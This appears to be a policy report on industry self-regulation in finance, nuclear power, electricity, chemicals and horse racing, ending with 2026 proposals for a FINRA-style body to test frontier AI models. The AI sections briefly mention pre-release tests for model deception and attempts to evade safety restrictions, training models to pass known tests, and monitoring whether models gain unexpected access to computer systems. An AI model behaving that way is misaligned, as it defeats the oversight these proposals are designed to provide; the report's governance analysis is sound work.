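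Two scandals damaged the system. From 1988, salespeople persuaded many people to leave their employers' pension schemes, or not to join them, and to buy worse private pensions instead. Firms eventually paid nearly £12 billion in compensation. In 1991, investigators discovered that the publisher Robert Maxwell had taken hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds. The fund managers' SRO had not noticed, even though one of its member firms managed much of this money.

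In May 1997 a new Labour government announced that it would replace the whole arrangement. It argued that two tiers of regulators were inefficient, confused investors and left nobody clearly responsible. A single statutory regulator, the Financial Services Authority, received its full powers on 1 December 2001.

Mis-selling continued under the new regulator. Banks sold payment protection insurance, meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost their job, to many people who did not need it or could never have claimed on it. They later paid back more than £38 billion. Some of those sales took place before the authority began regulating insurance sales in 2005, so the larger sum does not prove that it did worse than the SROs. But the British experience gives little support to the idea that a public regulator will prevent mis-selling simply because the industry does not run it.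 Parliament abolished the authority in 2013, after the banking crisis.

### The dispute over abolishing FINRA

FINRA's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Ann Wagner, the Republican who chaired a House hearing in December 2023, criticised it as both too powerful and too timid, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023).

Conservative critics mostly object that FINRA is unaccountable. The Heritage Foundation's *The Fifth Branch of Government Needs To Go* (2025) argues that brokers must pay FINRA's fees and fines to stay in business, yet its board meets in secret and it is not subject to freedom of information law. It calls on Congress to return FINRA's powers to the SEC, or at least to make FINRA much more transparent. Republican senator Hagerty (2026) questioned why FINRA was raising members' fees by $450 million through 2029 instead of cutting its large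 operating expenses.

Investor advocates worry that FINRA is too close to the industry. At a hearing in March 2026, Jennifer Shaw of the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association said that investors win fewer than 30% of the hearings in FINRA's arbitration system, where customers bring most disputes with brokers. This figure is weak evidence by itself, because firms may settle the strongest claims before a hearing. Her figures on payment are stronger evidence. In 2024, 37 cents of every dollar that arbitrators awarded to investors went unpaid, according to Longo (2026), in *Dem Lawmaker Questions If Finra Should Be Folded into SEC*. Shaw proposed a compensation fund that brokerages would pay for, which would help these investors whether or not Congress kept FINRA.

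In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues from the history of finance that SROs can play a narrow role in a regulatory system but cannot replace public oversight. He also warns against rules that entrench a few established companies at the public's expense. The Nasdaq and accounting cases support him, since in both the government had to correct a private body that would not act against its own members.

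FINRA's defenders first argue that its members, not taxpayers, pay for it. This only partly answers the abolitionists, because Congress could charge brokers for public regulation too. The scale of FINRA's work is a stronger argument. The Heritage Foundation commentary itself puts FINRA's staff at 4,200 and the SEC's at about 4,100, so an SEC that took over FINRA's work would need roughly twice as many staff, or somewhat fewer after FINRA's recent cuts. In 2025, FINRA carried out routine examinations equal in number to about 30% of its member firms. The SEC, which regulates larger investment advisers directly, examined about 15% of them in fiscal year 2022. Examinations differ in depth, but the gap suggests that brokers might get less attention under the SEC unless Congress gave it more money.

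Defenders also cite the industry's expertise. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, has argued that today's complicated markets need a regulatory structure with "more industry voice", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'*. The Nasdaq dealers, however, used their expertise and voice to protect their spreads. Industry knowledge helps most when the people who have it do not decide which members to investigate.

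Nobody has tested an alternative at FINRA's present scale. The SEC directly regulated the minority of brokers that stayed outside the NASD before membership became compulsory in 1983. This strained the SEC's resources, which is a reason for caution about abolishing FINRA, although the SEC was much smaller then. Abolition now seems more likely to come from Congress than from the courts. A federal district court rejected Alpine Securities' broader constitutional challenge in April 2026, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by Joseph Hoefer, who works for an advocacy firm. Other challenges continue.

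### The missing comparison group

Researchers would need to compare similar brokers under each kind of regulator to know whether FINRA protects investors better than a government agency would. Egan and colleagues come closest, finding similar patterns of misconduct and rehiring among people registered only with FINRA and those registered as investment advisers with the SEC. That counts mildly against the view that government supervision would solve the problem. But about 84% of the SEC-registered advisers were also FINRA brokers, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two regulators.

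Even with separate groups, misconduct records would be a poor measure of actual misconduct, because a stricter regulator records more of it. Suppose two regulators each oversee 1,000 brokers, of whom 100 cheat. One catches 70 and the other 20. The stricter regulator's brokers have a recorded misconduct rate of 7% and the laxer one's 2%, although the two groups are equally dishonest.

Large frauds are also hard to use as evidence against self-regulation. Bernard Madoff ran a fraud for decades from a firm whose brokerage belonged to the NASD and later to FINRA, and neither stopped him. But his case is evidence against FINRA only if a public regulator would have done better, and the SEC did not stop him either, despite detailed warnings that began in 1992.

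The SEC would produce better evidence if it re-inspected firms at random and published the results. It already reviews some individual FINRA examinations, but GAO explains that it typically does so after signs of a problem, such as its own examiners finding a deficiency that FINRA did not. A sample chosen that way cannot show how often FINRA misses deficiencies. A new SRO could run a test that FINRA no longer can. If it cannot inspect every member in its first year, it can choose the first group by lottery and later have outside inspectors check whether those firms commit fewer violations than the firms still waiting.

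## What the record in nuclear power, electricity, chemicals and horse racing shows

In the chemical industry and American horse racing, unlike in finance, we can compare firms inside the scheme with firms outside it. Many chemical companies never joined their industry's safety programme, and some racetracks still operate outside HISA's rules. Nuclear power and electricity have no such comparison group, but investigators have documented in detail how the private regulators in those industries responded to serious failures.

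### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains that INPO has no legal authority over the utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses plants and enforces the legal minimum, while INPO presses utilities to exceed it.

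*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. It watched operators work in a simulator and looked at training, maintenance and attitudes to safety. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

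Accounting firms also reviewed one another before 2002, and had good reason to be lenient. INPO is better protected against leniency because permanent staff take part in every inspection and nobody inspects their own utility. It can also afford experts. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, about $950,000 per reactor, and it paid salaries comparable to the industry's.

INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011, about 40% of plants had a 1, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president reads out the ratings to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, and an executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. Executives sometimes respond by offering to lend staff to a struggling plant. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

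Utilities also pay less to insure plants with top ratings through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers plant damage, decontamination and interruptions to power production. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and the oil spill commission reported that none had ever tried.

Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because the insurer bears part of the loss. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. NEIL is unusually well placed to prevent losses because INPO supplies it with expert inspections. It is also a mutual, so its member utilities share the cost of one another's accidents and have a financial reason to want careless members found.

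### Peach Bottom

The case of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of whether private pressure could change a company that resisted it. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described it in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the company's top executives |
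| December 1985 | INPO inspects earlier than scheduled and gives the plant the lowest rating, 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO inspects again and raises the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports of operators sleeping on duty |
| August 1987 | The company submits a recovery plan; INPO tells its directors that the improvements are unlikely to last |
| September 1987 | INPO rates the plant 5 again |
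| January 1988 | INPO asks the company to show its findings to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |
| April 1989 | The NRC approves a restart |

The oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate's letter gives a different explanation. In late 1986 the company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional. The engineers told managers what the operators were doing, and when that failed, they told the NRC. Witnesses later interviewed by the company described operators playing video games and having rubber band fights. One said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

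INPO had identified weak management years earlier, but it did not know how bad the operators' conduct was. The plant kept running for more than a year after receiving INPO's lowest rating. The NRC had also missed a warning in June 1985 when, by its own account, one of its inspectors saw an operator apparently asleep at the controls.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. When the company refused to let INPO read the interviews, Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts, and the company relented. Pate complained in a letter that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had been held responsible. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs too.

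By then, ignoring criticism had become too expensive for the company. The shutdown cost it about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That total included its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history, but the fine was tiny compared with the cost of repairs and of buying electricity elsewhere.

*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, describes nuclear self-regulation as a surprising success and an example of what a community of firms can achieve. The case of the Peach Bottom plant supports a more limited conclusion. INPO understood the management failures there well and helped force a change of leadership, but more than two years of its private criticism had achieved little before the NRC closed the plant.

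### What secrecy costs

INPO told GAO that publishing its reports would make plant staff less candid and encourage utilities to defend themselves instead of aiming for excellence. The NRC has therefore agreed to keep the reports confidential. Under its 1990 procedures, NRC inspectors had to read them and check that utilities had reported any serious safety problems to the agency, but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them.

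This arrangement sometimes left the public uninformed. Over two years, the NRC issued about 180 notices about potential safety problems but decided against roughly 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry. One of the notices it didn't issue concerned faulty settings on pressure relief valves at three plants. INPO had warned the utilities confidentially, so people living near the plants did not receive the warning. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

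Private inspections can also replace public ones. The NRC did ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. Its ordinary inspections continued, and GAO found no evidence that by 1991 the NRC was relying on INPO's inspections instead of its own.

The campaign group Public Citizen later obtained what it said were INPO's reports for 1992 and 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that the NRC's public documents mentioned fewer than half of the problems in those reports. INPO had noted 35 problems with operators' training and qualifications, while the NRC had noted 13. The NRC replied that INPO's inspectors naturally find more problems because INPO's standards go beyond safety. This is a fair point about the total, but it is less reassuring about training, which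 affects how operators respond in an emergency.

### Why nuclear plants became safer

American nuclear plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns by 2011 than in the 1980s, and the oil spill commission reports a sixfold reduction in the rate of radiation accidents. INPO probably contributed, but every US nuclear utility belonged to it, so there were no non-member plants to compare. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

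Changes in ownership also mattered. When states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. INPO inspected both groups, so its existence cannot explain the difference. A likely reason is that an owner who sells power at market prices loses revenue whenever a fault stops the reactor.

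In March 2026 the NRC approved reductions in its own inspections, including an engineering inspection every three years instead of annually, according to Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*. It justifies the reductions partly by utilities' strong performance. It will not review its agreement with INPO until after an assessment due in December 2028. INPO may become more important in the meantime, but under the model of government threat, private enforcement can weaken when the public threat does.

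### Electricity: standards with the force of law

In August 2003, overgrown trees touched power lines in Ohio, and the resulting failures cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. NERC's reliability standards were voluntary at the time, and investigators found that companies had violated several of them. In 2005 Congress made such standards mandatory for owners, operators and users of the main power grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC, approved the first set in 2007.

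Teams of industry specialists usually draft a standard. Companies and other registered voters then comment on it and vote in separate groups, to keep large utilities from outvoting everyone else. If the draft wins enough support, the board of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) can adopt it and send it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves or returns it. In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards before it, but told NERC to revise 56 of those 83.

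FERC cannot rewrite a standard. It can order NERC to propose one on a specific matter, but it cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The SEC, by contrast, can write the missing rule for FINRA. FERC's limited power protects the industry's expertise from political interference, but it also gives companies that dislike a standard more opportunity to delay it.

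Cold weather exposed this weakness. In February 2011, freezing temperatures shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states, and staff at FERC and NERC recommended better protection against the cold. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. A worse freeze in 2021 cut off power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, and at least 210 people died, according to the two bodies' inquiry. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather rules later that year, and in 2023 it approved stricter ones while ordering NERC to strengthen them further. FERC shares the blame for the delay because it could have ordered NERC to propose a binding standard after 2011.

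Regional bodies do most of NERC's inspections and propose penalties. They start with a range based on how much risk the broken requirement was meant to prevent and how badly the company violated it. Repeated violations or concealment raise the penalty, while self-reporting, cooperation and a good compliance programme reduce it. NERC then files the penalty with FERC, and it takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it or the company asks for a review.

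In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cyber security standards, the largest penalty for such violations up to then. The company responsible had agreed to pay it in a settlement. NERC judged that 13 of the violations posed a serious risk, 62 a moderate risk and 52 a minimal one. The penalty averages about $79,000 per violation, but the average is a poor guide to how NERC treated any single one, because it was also punishing their shared causes. It blamed a lack of involvement by management and poor coordination between departments, and the settlement required the company to improve both.

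NERC withheld the company's name so that attackers could not exploit the weaknesses. FERC and NERC have since stopped publishing such cases, which protects the information better but prevents customers and investors from judging whether the penalties are adequate. It also removes the pressure of public embarrassment, so compliance depends more on the fines and NERC's follow-up.

Making the standards mandatory closed the gap that the 2003 blackout exposed. It is much harder to say how many blackouts this has prevented, because the rules apply across the country, large blackouts are rare, and the weather and the mix of power plants have changed since 2007.

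### Chemicals: membership without punishment

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and communication with neighbours. The association could expel a company that failed to comply, but the programme relied mostly on informal pressure. At industry meetings, for example, executives of leading companies urged laggards to follow the codes.

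King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough by comparing the toxic emissions that companies reported for thousands of American plants from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

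A scheme that does not punish violations attracts poor performers, because companies with bad reputations have more to gain from looking responsible.

| Annual amounts | Heavy polluter | Clean company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of membership | $3 million | $1 million |
| Membership fee | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of following the codes | $4 million | $0.2 million |
| Gain from joining and ignoring the codes | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
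| Gain from joining and following the codes | −$1.5 million | $0.3 million |

If nobody checks compliance, the heavy polluter gains $2.5 million by joining without changing anything. If the association reliably expels violators, the polluter stays out or cleans up enough to make membership affordable. The clean company can join in either case, but it may leave once the public associates the programme with its dirtiest members.

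Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They weighted emissions by toxicity and adjusted statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Membership raised a plant's pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of progress. This may be because membership reduced pressure from regulators and neighbours. The estimate depends on how well the statistical adjustment works, but it points in the same direction as the earlier study.

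The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant and brings bad publicity to the whole industry, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less attention. Firms therefore had stronger reasons of their own to follow the safety codes than the pollution codes.

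These studies mostly cover Responsible Care before the mid-2000s, when American members first had to have outside auditors certify their management systems. So they are better evidence about unchecked promises than about the programme today.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) looked beyond the chemical industry at facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. It compared facilities that had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to police themselves and report their own violations with similar facilities that had not. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had poor compliance records or had made it under an explicit threat of punishment.

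A company that faces imminent punishment may promise anything to avoid it, while regular inspections make it risky to break the promise later. This may explain the last result, which seems to contradict the idea that government threats make self-regulation work. An SRO therefore has reason to inspect a troubled firm more closely if it applies for membership.

### Horse racing: a comparison with outsiders

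HISA's safety rules took effect in July 2022 and its anti-doping rules in 2023. Trainers, veterinarians and others who work with horses at tracks under its authority must register with it, so it can enforce its rules by excluding people from racing. HISA collects about 7,000 veterinary treatment records a day, which its staff can use to look for danger before a horse breaks down.

The table shows how many horses died as a result of racing per 1,000 starts. A start is one horse running in one race.

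| Period | Tracks under HISA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Before HISA | 2.00 at all tracks reporting |
| 2022 | HISA's rules began in July | 1.25 at all tracks reporting |
| 2023 | 1.23 | 1.32 nationally, including HISA tracks |
| 2024 | 0.90 | |
| 2025 | 1.04 | 1.21 at US tracks outside HISA |
| January–March 2026 | 0.95 | |
| April–June 2026 | 1.01 | |

The rate had already fallen by more than a third between 2009 and 2022, so HISA cannot have caused the whole decline. Daily Racing Form's *Fatalities at HISA tracks drop during first quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the industry had been tightening its medication rules during the past decade.

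In 2025 the death rate at HISA tracks was 14% lower than at non-HISA tracks in states such as Louisiana, Texas and West Virginia. HISA (2026) presents this as evidence that national standards make racing safer, but the two groups may also differ in their horses, track surfaces and prize money. The gap narrowed in 2025 because the rate rose at HISA tracks and fell at the others. HISA suggests that its rules may have improved safety elsewhere as people and horses moved between tracks. This movement could also distort the comparison, because HISA says that tracks outside its authority accept people who have violated its rules. Some of the danger may therefore have moved instead of disappearing, much as some bad brokers moved into insurance.

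Quarterly figures are even harder to interpret. The percentages that HISA (2026) published for the second quarter of 2026 imply about 41 deaths in roughly 40,600 starts. For rare and independent events, the typical variation due to chance is about the square root of the number:

√41 ≈ 6 deaths, or about 0.16 per 1,000 starts.

HISA reported that the rate had fallen 18.5% from the same quarter a year earlier, or about 0.23 per 1,000 starts. Chance affects both quarters, so a change that large could easily occur even if racing had not become safer.

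The rate also depends on what happens after an injury. A new HISA foundation pays to treat horses with career-ending injuries that can be healed. That quarter, it saved two horses that their owners would otherwise have had put down after racing injuries. Without it, the rate would have been 1.06. The number of serious injuries would therefore be a better measure of whether racing itself is becoming safer.

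### What separates the stronger cases from the weaker ones

Members could not easily leave the stronger schemes. A power company cannot opt out of NERC's standards, and a nuclear operator that leaves INPO puts its insurance at risk. A chemical company could leave Responsible Care and keep operating, so the association could not demand much from a reluctant member. But binding powers alone are not enough. NERC had them throughout the decade when cold-weather protection remained voluntary.

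A public authority also has to be able to act when the private body cannot. Peach Bottom's managers resisted INPO until the NRC had shut their plant. In offshore drilling, the death rate per hour worked from 2004 to 2009 was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission attributed the difference to safety culture and regulation, since the work was inherently risky in both places.

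Members enforce rules more willingly when one firm's failure hurts them all. Nuclear utilities knew that another meltdown could threaten every plant, and they shared losses through their insurer. Responsible Care's mixed results fit this pattern, as they were better on accidents than on routine pollution. An SRO will need more outside pressure when the harm is gradual, hard to trace or borne by people who are not customers.

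Competition makes cooperation harder. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them served separate regions, so they could share staff and describe their mistakes without helping a rival. They also used similar technology, which made one plant's lessons useful at another. Oil companies compete for drilling rights and guard their methods, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that such differences would make it harder for them to copy INPO.

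A safety body also works better when it does not have to defend its members in politics. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil companies while lobbying on their behalf. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had increasingly come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every company could easily meet. The government then adopted many of those standards as regulations, which made the regulations weak too. The nuclear industry leaves lobbying to a separate association, so INPO can criticise a utility without undermining a lobbying campaign of its own.

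## The proposals for frontier AI

In mid-2026 the US government began restricting AI models case by case. After Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Thomas writes that the developers did not think this improvised approach was working, and apparently neither did the government.

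The proposals all concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, although each defines the group differently. The proposals differ mainly on who should decide whether a model is safe enough to release: a private body, a licensed assessor, a government agency or the developer itself.

### Plans for a supervised SRO

The best-known plan comes from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA. The federal government would oversee it and the industry would pay most of its costs. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run and modify.

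The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set thresholds on them. Any organisation whose model reached the thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab", whatever its nationality. Startups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Other tests would cover deception and attempts to get around safety restrictions.

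Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Developers would help write the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually create its own secret ones. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it any safer.

Hassabis does not propose fines, an appeal procedure or a rule for referring cases. His only sanction is exclusion from the American market, and the body could not use it during the voluntary phase. He expects Frontier Lab status to carry prestige, which may encourage companies to join but gives them little reason to delay a valuable product after a bad test result. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year and called his talks with the administration very positive (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global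 AI watchdog*, 2026). A week later, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that support was building.

Google had already adopted the FINRA structure in a June white paper on federal AI policy, calling its version a "FARO". Like Hassabis, Google wants the rules to cover foreign models. According to Thomas, the paper's long-term solution is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Developers would not have to repeat tests in every market, but each government would have to trust the others' testers.

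A third version came from inside the administration. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator of frontier AI, modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The SEC has more experience of supervising SROs than any other agency, but Thomas objects that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model poses a cyber or biological threat.

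The earlier plans broadly agree that the body should set standards a model must meet before release, but he also finds that none of them explains who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed or defied a decision.

### A detailed version of the SRO

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked at technology startups and the White House budget office, first proposed an SRO for AI in April. Under his proposal, membership would be compulsory for any American organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market exceed that threshold. Because it measures computation rather than capability, he expects a capability test to replace it eventually. The supervising agency would control the threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

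Thomas would build that agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that already evaluates advanced models. The agency would approve the SRO's rules and budget and hear appeals, and it could punish developers directly. It could also order the SRO to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's version was inadequate. This combines FERC's power to order a standard from NERC with the SEC's power to rewrite FINRA's rules.

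Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the SRO's board by two or three. Members would elect the industry governors together, so no company would have its own seat once membership had grown. A new independent governor would need votes from a majority of each group, so either group could block a candidate it distrusted. On a board the size of FINRA's, which has 12 public and 10 industry governors, a candidate would need the votes of at least seven public governors and six industry governors.

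The supervising agency could veto a candidate, but only the board could remove a governor. Thomas wants this protection because the President can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and he sees the SRO's board as the best remaining defence against sudden political changes. But a court might object to a board that government cannot remove if it followed the reasoning of Judge Duncan, who counted the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors among the powers that distinguish FINRA from the horse-racing authority.

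The SRO would enforce its rules mainly through examinations. Staff who had not designed the tests would audit how a developer selected its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. Models used only internally would also have to pass safety tests. If a developer disputed a finding, the SRO would try to agree a remedy and hold a formal hearing only if that failed. The developer could then appeal to the SRO's board, the supervising agency and finally a federal court.

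The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The agency would handle major violations that called for a substantial fine or the suspension of a model already in use. Thomas argues that members would want the SRO to enforce its rules because each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company would always gain from holding its rivals to it. That argument does not give members a reason to accept enforcement against themselves.

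He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year. To pay them, the SRO would charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Spreading the cost this way would give any single developer less influence over the budget. Developers' safety officers might also need a licence from the SRO to sign off on tests. They would be personally accountable for what they signed, and could keep the licence if they changed employers.

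Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if the SRO had certified the American version. Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download the published numbers that determine how they behave. A company deploying one would have to choose it from a register of tested models and declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still get hold of a banned model.

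He also concedes that an SRO may not be strictly necessary. Congress could let an ordinary agency pay high salaries, collect fees from industry and write rules quickly. He argues for an SRO because Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these advantages, but has repeatedly given them to SROs. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a partial counterexample, since the SEC controls it but companies and brokers fund it through fees.

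### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI standards body without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the project on 15 September. The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and are modelling it on FINRA. Unlike FINRA, it would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight.

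The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator has reported an October launch, but the companies do not appear to have confirmed it, so this report treats the body as still in preparation. The companies also do not appear to have published rules on membership, sanctions or appeals. Without a law giving it power, the body would have to rely on contracts between its members or on customers who insisted on its approval.

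### The antitrust dispute

Three leading competitors would write common rules for their own market. Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI developer, has objected that this would be a cartel. The legal risk depends on what the members agree to do.

Publishing a shared test carries fairly little antitrust risk, because each company still decides what to release. An agreement to hold back any model that fails is riskier, since it limits what customers can buy. If members also persuaded cloud companies to reject models without the authority's approval, an excluded developer could allege a boycott, as Harold Silver did against the New York Stock Exchange.

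An agreement to slow development would be the hardest to defend under antitrust law, which exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less or to delay production. Hassabis suggests that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that question to Congress.

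Courts are more tolerant of private product standards, if the process is fair. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an association whose model electrical code many American states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed the association's annual meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that the steel conduit makers had no immunity from antitrust law. It recognised that private standards can benefit consumers, but only if the procedure prevents companies with a financial interest from biasing the result.

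There is no public evidence that the authority has excluded anyone, so Cohere's charge is about what it could become. The founders could choose tests that suited their own models, or tests that cost a small company a far larger share of its revenue than they cost the founders. Published criteria and an independent appeal, as the British bodies have, would reduce the suspicion.

A statute would give more protection. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety. Until then, he suggests, the President could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The body created under the agreement could write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed them. The three companies would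 keep more control of the authority if they proceeded without government oversight, but they would give up the strongest defence against the charge that they are a cartel.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

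The accord provides for four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor how the company's models behave, including whether they gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. An internal team and an external auditor each monitor the models' safety. An independent board committee reviews whether the company is following the accord.

The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, but each company will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date.

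The accord carries no penalties. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding. Each company hires its own auditor, and a critical audit reaches only the company's board unless someone publishes it or passes it on. A company that falsely told customers it was complying could face a deception case, as with any other voluntary promise.

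### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed assessors

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July. Under the bill, private assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would check the largest developers. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs and the industry could not run them, so the bill would not create an SRO.

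As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large frontier developer has also had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had followed the plan.

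Only developers in the top tier would need an IVO. To be in that tier, a developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The annual auditor would check whether the company followed its own plan, while the IVO would judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. The IVO would also examine models the company used only internally.

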